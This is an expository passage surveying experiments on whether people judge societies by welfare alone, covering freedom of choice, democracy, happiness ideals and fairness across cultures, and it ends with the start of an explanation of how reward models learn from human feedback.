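The principle got much more support in a parallel case about four lung cancer patients. Two had a genetic defect that made treatment more expensive, and two had chosen a very expensive doctor, although every treatment worked. The government could pay half of the total bill. Of the students, 56% had it cover the extra cost of the defect and left the patients to pay for their own choice of doctor. At most 8% chose to have all four patients pay the same amount. Schokkaert thinks incentives matter little here, but I'm less sure, because more patients will soon choose expensive doctors if the government pays for them.

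Baron and Ilana Ritov's study of punishment removed incentives more thoroughly. Their 93 respondents, who included retired judges, economists, environmental activists and students, read about a woman left sterile by a birth-control pill and a child killed by a vaccine, and decided whether to fine the manufacturer. In one version, the fine couldn't deter anyone because it would be secret, those who knew of it were about to retire, and an insurer would pay it without raising its rates. Of the 72 people who imposed a fine in at least one of the cases and answered the question about this version, 24% reduced the fine, 10% increased it, and the rest left it unchanged.

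Baron explains these answers as people applying a familiar rule without asking what it is for. That seems more likely than a wish to give the company what it deserved, since an insurer would pay the fine and the company wouldn't be hurt by it.

His other experiment is harder to explain in this way. He asked 32 students to imagine distributing a dead millionaire's money to people who had suffered misfortunes. In one case, three people have the same painful back injury because each tripped over a rock on the pavement. A storm rolled one rock there, and careless builders were responsible for the other two. The victims never learn how the rocks got there, and the builders never learn that anyone was hurt. Other cases involved blindness and the loss of a job.

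Since the victims are equally badly off and nobody's behaviour can change, a welfarist has no reason to treat them differently. Half of the students gave every victim the same compensation. Fifteen of the other sixteen usually gave more to the victims of carelessness, often explaining that nobody was to blame for an accident of nature. It made no significant difference whether the careless people had been caught and punished, so the students don't seem to have been using compensation as a substitute for punishment.

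Baron calls this a bias, and he may be right that we shouldn't compensate people in this way, but the judgment still depends on something other than welfare. He also thinks that people have often come to hold such rules as moral convictions and keep them despite arguments against them, much as Ng thinks people come to value rights for their own sake. Nobody tested this by explaining the incentives to those fifteen students and asking them again.

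## Happiness against freedom

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state breeds people for particular jobs, conditions them from infancy to enjoy those jobs, and supplies a drug called soma for any unhappiness that remains. Most readers are appalled by this society even though nearly everyone in it is content. But readers may object to many things besides the lack of freedom, since Huxley's citizens also have no families and cannot read Shakespeare.

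A simpler case is a benevolent ruler who decides where people work, where they live and what they read. People can't choose otherwise, but the ruler judges so well that they wouldn't have wanted to, and everyone is exactly as happy as if they had chosen for themselves.

### What the ruler takes away

Suppose the ruler makes Clara a nurse, and she would have picked nursing from any list of jobs. Whether she has lost anything depends on why freedom matters:

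- If freedom matters only for the happiness it brings, she has lost nothing. Freedom is usually useful because people tend to know what suits them, but here the ruler knows just as well.
- If freedom is part of welfare, her life goes less well because she had no say in it, even though she feels the same.
- If freedom matters apart from welfare, a society that assigns jobs is worse than one that doesn't, even if Clara's life goes just as well in both.

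A person may value freedom for more than one reason, but only someone who values it apart from welfare is a pluralist about societies.

Some arguments for freedom are harder to classify. On a hybrid account of welfare, good things benefit a person only if she endorses having them. *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom* (2025) combines this account with the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's claim that people are unlikely to endorse what others force on them. Together, they give us a reason to protect people's freedom to go without things that would be good for them. If the argument is right, freedom helps people have good lives but needn't itself be part of what makes a life good. The argument applies to Clara if she resents her orders, but it has little force against Huxley's state, which conditions its citizens to endorse whatever they get.

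Freedom can also matter as a symbol. *The Symbolic Value of Freedom* gives the example of Nelson Mandela's release from prison, which mattered for more than the freedom of one prisoner. Similarly, someone might think that denying women the vote insults them, even if no woman minds or would have voted differently from the men. That seems to be a reason to value freedom apart from welfare.

An experimenter can test whether people value freedom only for its results by giving someone more options without giving her a better one. This test doesn't show whether people value freedom as part of welfare or apart from it, so the experimenter must also ask how well people's lives go.

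### Menus of hospitals

Economists usually assume that a menu of options is worth as much as the best option on it. On this view, if nursing is the job Clara would choose, a list of twenty jobs that includes it is worth no more to her than a list with only nursing on it. In *Freedom counts* (2025), Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues tested whether people agree. In March 2021, they surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

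Participants read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who are identical in every respect. Both need a low-risk operation followed by four days in hospital, and each man's insurance plan gives him a menu of one to three hospitals. The surgery is equally good at every hospital, and an independent agency has rated each one's comfort and its staff other than doctors. For each of fifteen pairs of menus, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and, "all things considered", which man had the best insurance plan.

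In the researchers' sense, a participant reveals that she attaches intrinsic value to freedom if three conditions hold for some pair of menus, A and B:

1. She thinks A offers more freedom than B.
2. She thinks the best hospital in B is at least as good as the best one in A.
3. She thinks A is better than B, all things considered.

In one pair, Mr Green's plan covers one hospital, rated 80% for staff and 75% for comfort. Mr Yellow's plan covers that hospital and a second, rated 71% for staff and 89% for comfort. Suppose a participant says that Mr Yellow has more freedom and that the first hospital is the best. Both men can go there, so their plans are equally good if only the best option counts. If she says Mr Yellow's plan is better, she gives some value to an option she thinks he shouldn't take. If she had said the second hospital was the best, we couldn't learn anything from her preference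 for his plan, because only he could go there.

In other, more demanding pairs, one plan covers a single hospital rated 81% and 92%, while the other covers three hospitals that are all worse on both ratings. Anyone who favours the three-hospital plan accepts a worse hospital in return for more choice.

Ferreira and colleagues call a pair a relevant case if a participant's answers meet the first two conditions. Participants had 7.15 relevant cases on average and favoured the freer plan in 48% of them. Among participants with at least one relevant case, 85% favoured the freer plan at least once and 58% did so at least three times. In some relevant cases, the freer plan's best hospital was worse than the other plan's. Of the participants who faced at least one such case, 34% favoured the freer plan in at least one of them.

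The 85% is weaker evidence than it seems, because mistakes could account for some of it. When the researchers matched each participant's overall judgments to a rule, they estimated that the average participant answered at random 30% of the time. With three possible answers, someone who cared only about the best hospital but made errors at this rate would still favour the freer plan in about one relevant case in ten, and would have about a one in two chance of doing so at least once in seven cases. The 48% is much better evidence, because such a person would favour the freer plan only about a tenth of the time. Participants were also fairly consistent. Of those who accepted a clearly worse best hospital for the sake of choice, about two thirds also did so when the difference in quality was smaller, compared with 31% of all participants for whom that second pair was a relevant case.

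Here are six of the fifteen pairs, with each hospital's staff rating followed by its comfort rating:

| Smaller menu | Larger menu | Favoured the freer plan, in relevant cases | Favoured the larger menu, all participants | Favoured the smaller menu, all participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/75 | The same, plus 71/89 | 69% | 60% | 8% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | The same, plus 68/88 | 59% | 41% | 15% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | The same, plus 20/30 | 49% | 25% | 28% |
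| 80/75, 95/95 | The same, plus 71/89 | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| 81/92 | 79/90, 77/91, 80/87 | 31% | 29% | 52% |
| 81/92 | 70/70, 50/71, 72/65 | 18% | 16% | 73% |

People valued an extra option less when it was poor or when an excellent hospital was already available. They were also less willing to accept a worse hospital in order to have a choice when the difference in quality was large.

Ferreira and colleagues use the pair with the terrible hospital, rated 20% and 30%, to rule out practical reasons for wanting more options, since it is hard to see what use this hospital could be. Nearly half of the participants for whom the pair was a relevant case, about 1,660 people, favoured the plan they thought freer. But only about 1,200 participants in the whole survey preferred the plan *with* the terrible hospital, so at least 450 of the 1,660 must have said that the plan without it was both freer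 and better. Perhaps they thought that a bad option makes a choice less free, or worried that the patient would pick it by mistake. Either way, their answers don't show that they value an extra option for its own sake.

### How much weight people give to choice

When participants judged freedom, the answers of 68% best fitted a rule based mainly on the number of hospitals, including 38% who seemed to consider nothing else. Hardly anyone judged freedom by whether a reasonable person might want the options, although many theorists think this matters.

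Their overall judgments varied much more. No single rule fitted more than 14% of participants, and the most common was to go by the best hospital alone. Another 12% seemed to go by the best hospital and use the number of hospitals only to break ties. Some people may therefore treat freedom only as a tiebreaker, but others accepted a worse hospital for more choice, so they must have given freedom more weight than that.

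People may have had practical reasons for some of these answers. A patient might change his mind about which hospital he prefers, but that is no reason to want a hospital that is worse in every way. A longer list is more likely to include a hospital near his home. The best hospital may also be full, and then even a poor alternative is better than nothing. Ferreira and colleagues discuss changes of mind and distance, and argue convincingly that neither explains most of the results. A shortage of beds is harder to dismiss, because it would give even the terrible hospital some use.

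Participants also answered the question about freedom just before they judged the plans overall. The researchers wanted them to weigh freedom against quality, but someone who has just said that Mr Yellow has more freedom may feel that their overall judgment should reflect this. Reversing the order of the first two questions made little difference to the main results, but the overall question always came last. A version that asks only the overall question would better test whether people were constructing their answers from what the survey had brought to mind.

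People may also judge a stranger's menu differently from their own, wanting the stranger to have choices that they would find a burden themselves. In an earlier laboratory experiment by two of the same researchers, Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, people valued a menu less than their favorite option on it, possibly because they feared choosing badly.

The results were similar in all ten countries. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the average number of times a participant showed that they valued freedom ranged from 2.89 in France to 3.98 in Turkey. Counting was also the most common way to judge freedom in every country. But Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice of Autonomy*, found that the desire to make one's own choices when choosing brings no practical benefit was widespread but differed starkly in strength between nine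 countries. The studies may disagree because people in different countries have similar views about what strangers should have, but differ in how much they like choosing for themselves.

### Why the hospitals don't test welfarism

Ferreira and colleagues say that participants compared the menus' "welfare", by which they mean each menu's overall value, not just how good it is for the patient. The researchers asked participants only which plan was best, all things considered.

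A participant who prefers Mr Yellow's plan may therefore think that having a choice makes him better off. Or she may think that it doesn't, but that it is still better for people to have choices. Only the second view conflicts with welfarism. The reasons for valuing freedom that Ferreira and colleagues take from the literature mostly support the first. These are Amartya Sen's suggestion that freedom is part of a person's well-being, John Stuart Mill's view that choosing develops judgment and self-control, and Robert Nozick's idea that autonomy allows people to lead meaningful lives. A welfarist with a broad view of welfare could accept all three.

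The study is good evidence against the view that people value a menu only for its best option, but it doesn't settle whether they judge by welfare alone. Asking participants which man was better off would have helped decide between the two explanations.

Judging a choice of hospitals is also very different from judging a whole society. Nobody forbids Mr Green to use the second hospital, which his insurance doesn't cover, whereas the ruler stops people from doing things. Ferreira and colleagues deliberately set aside this kind of interference, which was the same for both men, but they note that it may affect how people judge societies.

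### Voting for freedom

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) compiled 136 "aspects" of well-being from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists. These included happiness, health, family relationships and various freedoms. More than 4,600 Americans then made choices online. Some choices were personal decisions. For others, participants imagined everyone in the country voting on two policies that would affect the whole nation.

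In each policy vote, participants saw two to six aspects and which policy would make each one slightly, somewhat or much higher over the next four years. For example, one policy might make people somewhat happier, while the other gave them somewhat more freedom of choice. Participants were to treat everything else as equal. Because the researchers chose the aspects and the size of the differences at random, they could estimate how much a small improvement in each aspect added to a policy's appeal.

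Happiness and life satisfaction were among the aspects that mattered most, but some other aspects mattered at least as much. In personal choices, these included having resources and freedom of choice. In policy votes, people also gave a lot of weight to political rights, other people's morality, and compassion towards the poor and others who struggle.

This study goes further than the hospital study in that happiness was on the list, and participants had to assume it was equal if a vote didn't mention it. People who still gave a lot of weight to freedom therefore weren't just trying to make the next four years happier. They may still have been thinking about happiness after that, since political rights can protect people for much longer.

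The researchers were also unsure how to interpret the weight on freedom. One aspect was having many options in life "and the freedom to choose among them". *Web Appendix to "Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction"* (2013) says that people might want these options whether or not they use them, but that having them might also indicate how easily people can get other things they want. Clara's case depends on this distinction.

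The study can't show whether people value freedom apart from welfare, because its method counts everything they want as part of their well-being. Benjamin and colleagues describe their approach as "welfarist" in Sen's sense. If someone votes for political rights because she thinks a just society must have them, the method counts those rights as part of her well-being. A pluralist could explain the same vote without assuming that she expects to be better off.

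We also can't use these weights to predict how Americans would judge Huxley's society. The researchers measured small changes from the present, and warn that the weights may change as people's circumstances do. If the first few freedoms matter most, as the first few thousand dollars of income do, losing all freedom would be much worse than these weights suggest. For a later study, *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over half a million choices about 126 aspects and asked people how much of each they currently had. Data like these could help show whether people who feel less free give freedom more weight.

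### The price of free elections

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, asked about much larger differences. They surveyed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each participant compared seven pairs of imaginary societies, choosing one from each pair and rating both from 0 to 10. The descriptions varied at random in six ways:

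- whether people chose the government through free elections
- the participant's own income
- the average income
- whether there was public health insurance
- whether effort or personal connections mattered more for getting ahead
- how unequal incomes were

Free elections had the largest effect. They raised the chance that someone would choose a society by about 40 percentage points in Brazil and France, and by more than 50 in the United States. The researchers then used the ratings to estimate how much extra personal income would make up for losing each feature, as a percentage of the country's average income:

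| Feature | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| Public health insurance | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| Effort matters more than connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |
| Less income inequality | 2% | 40% | 1% |

Someone on an average income would therefore need roughly three times as much money to give up elections. But personal incomes in the experiment ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, so the researchers had to assume that the effect of small differences in income would continue in a straight line. If extra money matters less as people get richer, the true amount is higher. Participants may also have overlooked a 10% difference in income next to a stark statement that there were no free elections, but would have given much more weight to an offer to triple their income, in which case the true amount is lower. The ranking of elections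 above most of the other features is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Adserà and colleagues estimated that about three quarters of participants would favour a democracy over a society that differed only in lacking elections. Most of the others seemed to oppose democracy only weakly. The researchers also predicted how many people would switch as the undemocratic society improved in other ways. In France, a slight majority would choose the undemocratic society if it had public health insurance and effort mattered there, but the democracy had neither. Most Brazilians and Americans would still favour the democracy then, and a majority would abandon it only if the undemocratic society was also more equal and several times richer.

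This is strong evidence that people don't judge societies by income alone, but income is not the same as welfare, and the descriptions didn't include happiness. Someone who reads that a country has no free elections may imagine secret police and corrupt officials and conclude that its people are miserable. She may value elections only because they let people remove a bad government. Participants also knew what their own income would be in each society, so many were probably thinking about where they would rather live. Adding average happiness and life expectancy to the descriptions would rule out some of these explanations, though participants could still doubt that a happy dictatorship would stay happy.

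The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, has surveyed people about societies much closer to Huxley's. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) presented answers from the first 14,866 people to take the survey, which accompanied his book *Life 3.0*. Respondents chose among twelve possible futures from the book. In one, an AI is a benevolent dictator that enforces strict rules in a society that most of its members like.

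These respondents chose to take part, many probably because they had read the book or were already interested in AI, so we can't treat their preferences as those of the general public. The twelve futures also differ in many ways at once, including whether humans survive and whether superintelligent AI exists. Even if respondents overwhelmingly rejected the benevolent dictator, they might have done so because they didn't trust an AI to stay benevolent.

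### Comparing two equally happy societies

None of these studies described two equally happy societies, one free and one unfree, and asked which was better. A future study could adapt Ferreira and colleagues' menus to do this, changing people's options without changing what happens to them.

People in the free society would choose their own work, homes and reading, and elect their government. A ruler in the other society would assign each person exactly what she would have chosen. Each person would have the same job, income and length of life in both societies, and the same happiness of 8 out of 10. Participants would also read that later rulers will govern just as well. Some wouldn't believe it, so the experimenter should ask how happy they think the members of each society would really be.

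Even if participants accept the happiness figures, they may think that life under the ruler goes less well. The experimenter could address this by asking each participant how happy the ruler's subjects would have to be for their lives to go as well as free lives. Suppose a participant says that a life under the ruler with a happiness of 9 goes as well as a free life with a happiness of 8. She would then compare a free society at 8 with an unfree one at 9. By her own standards, everyone in the two societies has the same welfare, so a welfarist should say that the societies are equally good.

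| Happiness at which life under the ruler is as good as a free life at 8 | Better society at that point | How she values freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Neither | Only for the happiness it brings |
| 9 | Neither | As part of welfare |
| 8 | The free one | Apart from welfare |
| 9 | The free one | Both as part of welfare and apart from it |

The question about people's lives should probably ask who is "doing well", since Kneer and Haybron found that "good life" invites moral judgments. Participants will also make mistakes when matching the lives. If the figure starts at 8 and rises gradually, a participant may stop too soon and then prefer the free society only because she still thinks its members are better off. Starting half the participants at 10 and lowering the figure would reveal this problem.

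As in Rowland's version of the Boris story, participants give up no welfare by choosing freedom when welfare is equal, so the experimenter should keep raising happiness under the ruler until the participant switches. A participant who switches at 9.1 uses freedom as little more than a tiebreaker, while one who switches only at 10 gives it a lot of weight.

Researchers could also usefully vary details that shouldn't matter if people have settled views. Some participants could read that the ruler abolished elections last year, and others that the country has never had any. Some could judge the societies before answering questions about freedom, and others afterward. If these changes reversed most people's rankings, it would be a mistake to put those people in any row of the table.

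Huxley's society needs a separate version because the ruler gives people what they already want, whereas Huxley's state shapes what they want. Even if the state offered every citizen every job, its conditioning would still lead nearly all of them to pick the one it had bred them for. Anyone who judges freedom by counting options would have to call that offer a great increase in freedom. If participants disagreed, that would suggest they care about where people's desires come from as well as how many options people have.

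## Differences between cultures

Researchers have mostly recruited whoever was easiest to reach. All the participants in Caviola and colleagues' population experiments were American, and several of the studies of good lives and experience machines used Mechanical Turk. Yaari and Bar-Hillel relied mainly on applicants to a single Israeli university, Schokkaert on Belgian students, and Cooper and colleagues on 297 people in Britain.

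Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Attitudes to inequality* that many experimenters recruit students at their own universities for purely practical reasons. The paper also cites a well-known complaint that behavioural scientists generalise about all humans from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies.

A narrow sample can refute a universal claim. If some Belgians care about desert for its own sake, then not everybody judges societies by welfare alone. But such a sample can't show that most people in the world are pluralists, or that they want three quarters of a population to be happy before they call a world good. Even the direction of an effect may differ elsewhere, since people probably learn some of their views about freedom and fairness from the society they grow up in.

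### How much happiness people would choose

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked people how much of various good things they would choose if they could have any amount. Their first study had 2,392 participants from Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States. The second covered 27 countries. The paper's abstract gives 6,239 participants for this study, but 5,650 remained after the researchers removed people who lived elsewhere or failed an attention check.

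The happiness scale ran from 0 ("only sadness, no happiness ever") to 100 ("only happiness, no sadness ever"). Participants used similar scales for pleasure, freedom, self-esteem and health. Average answers were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of participants chose 100 for health, but fewer than one in ten did for happiness. For IQ and lifespan, participants could enter any number. The average ideal IQ was about 123, and the median ideal lifespan was 90 years, or 120 if they could take a pill that kept them young.

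The researchers expected people to choose lower ideals in what they call holistic cultures, those shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions stress that good and bad experiences depend on each other, that everything changes, and that people are connected to those around them. Across the five scales, people in holistic cultures chose an average of 74 in the first study and 72 in the second, compared with 80 and 78 elsewhere. Their ideals were lower on every scale in both studies, including freedom. However, the average gap between the groups was only about six points, and both groups' averages were at least twenty points below the maximum.

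### Whether moderation conflicts with welfarism

Dora would choose a happiness of 75 because she thinks a life with some sadness goes better than a life with none. She prefers a society where everyone is at 75 to one where everyone is at 95 because she thinks people in the first are better off. Dora rejects hedonism and doesn't want to maximise happiness, but she still judges societies by welfare alone.

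A respondent who prefers a society with a happiness level of 75 to one with 95 disagrees with welfarism only if she thinks the people at 95 have better lives. Even a hedonist might choose 75 if he believed that people who are never sad soon stop enjoying anything. Strictly, he shouldn't, because the question fixes the level of happiness, but readers often bring in such beliefs anyway.

Participants who don't think the happiest life is the best one would be a problem for anyone repeating the population experiments in more countries. Caviola and colleagues asked participants to choose between 1,000 people in the greatest bliss imaginable and a much larger, less happy population. A participant who thinks the less happy lives go better will choose the larger population even if she cares only about average welfare, and the researchers will count her answer as totalist, meaning based on total welfare.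 They could avoid this by first asking participants which level of happiness makes for the best life.

### Ideals for society

Hornsey and colleagues also asked participants for the ideal level of nine things in their own country: friendliness, morality, equality of opportunity, ambition, absence of crime, freedom, creativity, advanced technology and national security. Averaged across the nine, the ideal levels didn't differ reliably between holistic and other cultures in either study. In the first study, the averages were 71 in holistic cultures and 73 in the others.

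This result matters more here than the ones about people's own lives, because someone may want a moderate life for herself without thinking that a society should be moderately free or fair. If cultures disagreed about the ideal life but agreed about the ideal society, how much happiness Japanese people want for themselves would be a poor guide to how they rank societies.

But the evidence for agreement is weak. Happiness wasn't among the nine items, so we don't know whether these cultures agree about how happy a society should be. In the second study, people in holistic cultures did choose less freedom and creativity for society. The estimated overall gap in ideals for society was 0.15 standard deviations, but the true gap could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.4. The estimated gap in ideals for oneself was 0.39, so the two gaps could be equally large.

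Individual countries did differ a great deal. These are some of the averages from the second study:

| Country | Ideal for one's own life | Ideal for society |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 84 | 72 |
| Philippines | 82 | 82 |
| United States | 81 | 79 |
| Chile | 75 | 62 |
| Germany | 72 | 70 |
| Japan | 71 | 71 |
| South Korea | 64 | 61 |

Across all 27 countries, ideals for society ranged from 61 to 82, about as widely as ideals for people's own lives, but the differences didn't follow the division between holistic and other cultures. For example, Chile's ideals for society were among the lowest, although it isn't a holistic culture by the researchers' definition.

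Hornsey and colleagues suggest that holistic traditions may encourage modesty about oneself in particular. If so, a person who asks for a happiness of 70 may be avoiding greed rather than saying that 70 is best for her. They also suggest that people may find a perfect society harder to imagine than a perfect life, which would make their answers noisier and hide a real difference.

### Whether maximising happiness is a Western aim

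In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) argue that Western societies are unusual in wanting as much happiness as possible. They reanalysed two surveys with 19,986 participants in 66 countries. Participants rated how much an "ideal or perfect person" would agree with statements about being satisfied with life.

In the newer survey, 97% thought this person would be at least a little happy, but only about 15% chose the highest level. In Germany and Iceland, about 85% thought the ideal was to be "very happy" or more. In Bhutan, 81.5% set the ideal lower, as did at least 70% in Ghana, Japan, Nigeria and Pakistan. Ideals tended to be higher in countries that were more individualistic, educated, technologically advanced, rich and democratic. The correlation with a combined measure of these features was 0.51 after the researchers adjusted for how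 satisfied people actually were.

The pattern is less clearly Western than the title suggests. The highest ideals were in Northwestern and Central Europe, but in the newer survey's chart the United States and Canada are in the lower half, close to China, and Australia is lower still. Hornsey and colleagues found a different pattern, in which Mexican, Brazilian, Filipino and Indonesian participants had some of the highest ideals for their own lives and the Germans were almost level with the Japanese.

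The two teams asked different questions, which may explain much of the disagreement. One asked how happy participants would choose to be, and the other asked how satisfied a perfect person would be. Krys and colleagues mention the Japanese value of constant self-improvement, which can conflict with being satisfied. Someone who holds this value might say that a perfect person is never quite satisfied, even if she thinks satisfaction is good for people. The researchers also accept that participants may have described the person they ought to be rather than the one they would like to be.

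The surveys support the claim that few people anywhere set the ideal at the maximum, and that countries differ in how close their ideals come to it. They are weaker evidence that maximising happiness is a distinctively Western aim. Krys and colleagues propose counting meaning, harmony and spirituality as parts of well-being alongside happiness, in proportions that vary between cultures. A welfarist can accept this proposal, since it is an account of what makes lives go well.

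### Six dollars in sixty countries

Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden have tested attitudes to luck and merit on a much larger scale. *Fairness Across the World*, published in a journal in September 2026, reports their experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant decided about two real workers who had done the same task, one of whom had received a $6 bonus and the other nothing. Participants could leave the bonuses as they were, share some of the money or make the bonuses equal.

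Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* gives the exact options and the average results from the working paper. The inequality score is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 if the participant shares some of the money, and 0 if both workers get the same amount.

| Who got the bonus | Possible final bonuses | Average inequality |
|---|---|---|
| The winner of a lottery | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 and $3 | 0.366 |
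| The more productive worker | The same | 0.678 |
| The winner of a lottery, with half of any transfer lost | $6 and $0, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 and $2 | 0.417 |

Productivity raised the score by 0.31, while the cost of sharing raised it by only 0.05. Almås and colleagues say that this cost made people more accepting of inequality in only about a third of the countries. Many people gave up $2 of the $6 total to make two strangers equal.

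Norwegians accepted the least inequality and Chinese participants the most, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. Tungodden told Science Norway that people all over the world accept more inequality when it reflects performance. But the source of inequality mattered less to participants outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They accepted more inequality from luck and less from merit than participants in OECD countries did. In China, India and many poorer countries, few people both accepted inequality from merit and objected to inequality from luck.

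People who share a lottery winner's bonus but not a productive worker's are responding to more than the amounts of money. As with the glassblowers, a welfarist can explain part of this as compensation for effort, but many people's answers probably reflect beliefs about what workers deserve. The evidence for this is weaker in countries where few people treat the two bonuses differently.

The researchers describe people who leave the lottery winner's bonus alone as libertarian, because they accept whatever luck or performance produced. Some of these participants may not hold that principle. The workers have $6 between them either way, so someone who cared only about the total would have no reason to redistribute the money. Others might think it isn't their place to interfere with a stranger's pay.

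Some of the disagreement may be about whether luck exists. Tungodden told Science Norway that people in some cultures don't believe in luck and see a meaning in every event. A participant who thinks the lottery winner was meant to win may oppose arbitrary inequality as much as a Norwegian does.

In a related experiment, described in *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025), more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalise the earnings of two children who had done the same task when only one had received a reward. Norwegians were far more likely to do so. Tungodden says that the Chinese adults accepted inequality from luck almost as readily between five-year-olds as between adults, which makes it less likely that they were thinking about markets or careers. But an adult who leaves a child with nothing may think that children benefit from learning about disappointment, which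 would be a concern for the child's welfare.

People within each country also disagree. In an earlier study by the same economists, similar proportions of Norwegians and Americans rewarded merit but not luck. Norway had more people who always equalised, and the United States had more who accepted inequality from either source. Views also differed by age in another study, where most Norwegian fifth-graders wanted equal shares whatever each child had done, while most children from seventh grade onwards rewarded performance.

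### Too much money

Trager and Atari (2025), in *The immorality of too much money*, asked 4,351 people in 20 countries how morally wrong it is to have too much money, on a scale from 1 ("not wrong at all") to 5 ("extremely wrong"). Respondents condemned it most in Russia, Switzerland and Ireland and least in Peru, Argentina and Mexico. But in every country, the average answer was between "not wrong at all" and "moderately wrong".

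People in richer and more equal countries condemned excessive wealth more. Trager and Atari suggest that people tend to justify the economic system they live in. But with only 20 countries, it is hard to separate equality from wealth, since equal countries are often rich. In the researchers' full model, which includes national income, the link with inequality is no longer statistically significant. (Their text gives a significant result for this model, but the figure comes from the one without national income.)

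The question about excessive wealth is a poor guide to how people rank societies. Someone might think a billionaire does nothing wrong by being rich, yet think a society with less inequality is better. Judgments of excessive wealth correlated only weakly (0.11) with how far people treated inequality as a moral issue. Participants in richer countries may also set a higher threshold for "too much" than those in poorer countries.

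People who cared more about moral purity, such as self-control and keeping body and soul clean, condemned excessive wealth slightly more. In a follow-up with 315 Americans, people who cared more about purity were also more likely to condemn other kinds of excess, including too much happiness. These participants were not asked to rank societies, but if someone thinks that great happiness is good for a person but morally wrong, and ranks a very happy society lower for that reason, she isn't judging by welfare alone.

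### Words, scales and beliefs

People in two countries can give different answers because of how a question was translated, even if their values are the same. Hornsey and colleagues had their questionnaires translated and then translated back, which catches mistakes but can't ensure that a word has the same meaning in both languages. Even in English, Kneer and Haybron got different answers when they asked about being "happy", "doing well" and having a "good life". A translator may have to use one word for two of these, or choose between several words for one.

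Some questions may seem strange to people however they are worded. Krys and colleagues quote a Japanese adult who, when a researcher asked whether he was happy, replied that he had never thought about such a thing in his whole life. If he then rated his happiness from 0 to 100, he would surely be making up the number on the spot.

People in some cultures also avoid the ends of rating scales, which could make their ideals look more moderate than they are. Hornsey and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains their results:

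- The differences also appeared when people typed in an IQ or a lifespan. With the pill that kept them young, the median ideal was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere.
- Filipinos and Indonesians gave high ratings, although their cultures are Asian and collectivist.
- The ratings of society showed no reliable difference, and a habit of avoiding extremes should have affected those too.

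The lifespan answers are the best evidence, because that question had no upper limit to avoid. The argument from society is the weakest, because that comparison was imprecise. In Krys and colleagues' surveys, the bias may go in the opposite direction, since they report that extreme answers are more common in less developed countries. That should have raised the ideals there, yet they were generally lower.

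Asking participants which of two societies is better avoids most of the problems caused by cultural differences in how people use rating scales, because participants can't choose a middle answer unless the experimenter offers one. When researchers do use ratings, they can compare each person's ratings of a free and an unfree society instead of comparing, say, Japanese and American ratings of the free one. Someone who avoids extreme ratings will still rate the society she prefers higher, but the gap will be smaller. Researchers can therefore compare the direction of people's preferences across countries more reliably than their strength.

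Beliefs about the effects of happiness are harder to deal with. Krys and colleagues mention research on why some people are averse to happiness. Some think being happy makes misfortune more likely, and others think pursuing happiness makes someone a worse person or harms those around her. A person who fears misfortune wants a good life as much as anyone and disagrees only about how to get one. Similarly, people who have lived under different governments may disagree about whether the ruler's subjects would stay happy. Experimenters should therefore ask participants in every country how happy they expect each society's members to be, and compare answers only among participants with the same expectations.

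### What holds steady and what varies

Some effects seem to go in much the same direction around the world. People usually accept more inequality when it comes from performance than from luck, and the source of the inequality matters more to them than the cost of sharing. In the ten-country survey of hospital menus, many people in every country placed some value on freedom of choice itself, beyond the value of the best option. Few people in any large survey wanted the maximum possible happiness.

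Countries differ much more over whether inequality caused by luck should be corrected, with China and Norway at opposite ends. They also differ in how strongly people want to make their own choices and in how happy they think an ideal life would be.

Researchers don't know whether most of the other findings hold across cultures. They have hardly tested whether people outside the United States prefer a small, very happy population to a large, fairly happy one, or whether people outside Britain would give up as much life satisfaction for equality. They have also rarely run experience machine experiments outside Western countries. Given Hornsey and colleagues' results, the population experiments would be especially worth repeating in Japan or South Korea, where people may not agree that the happiest lives are the best ones.

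## What human feedback would teach a model about unfamiliar societies

People who compare imaginary societies in an experiment know they are judging societies, but most people whose judgments shape AI systems are comparing two answers from a chatbot, perhaps about a recipe or some computer code. Developers use their choices to train the chatbot. If someone later asks it whether a happy society under a benevolent ruler is better than a less happy free one, its answer will depend partly on those choices.

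### How a reward model learns from choices

Developers first train a chatbot's language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of writing, a stage called pretraining. They then show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer each person prefers. They use this human feedback to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that predicts people's choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it tends to produce answers with high scores.

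Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two options, the probability that someone chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \quad \text{where } \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 88% if A's score is 2 higher, and 98% if it is 4 higher. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it.

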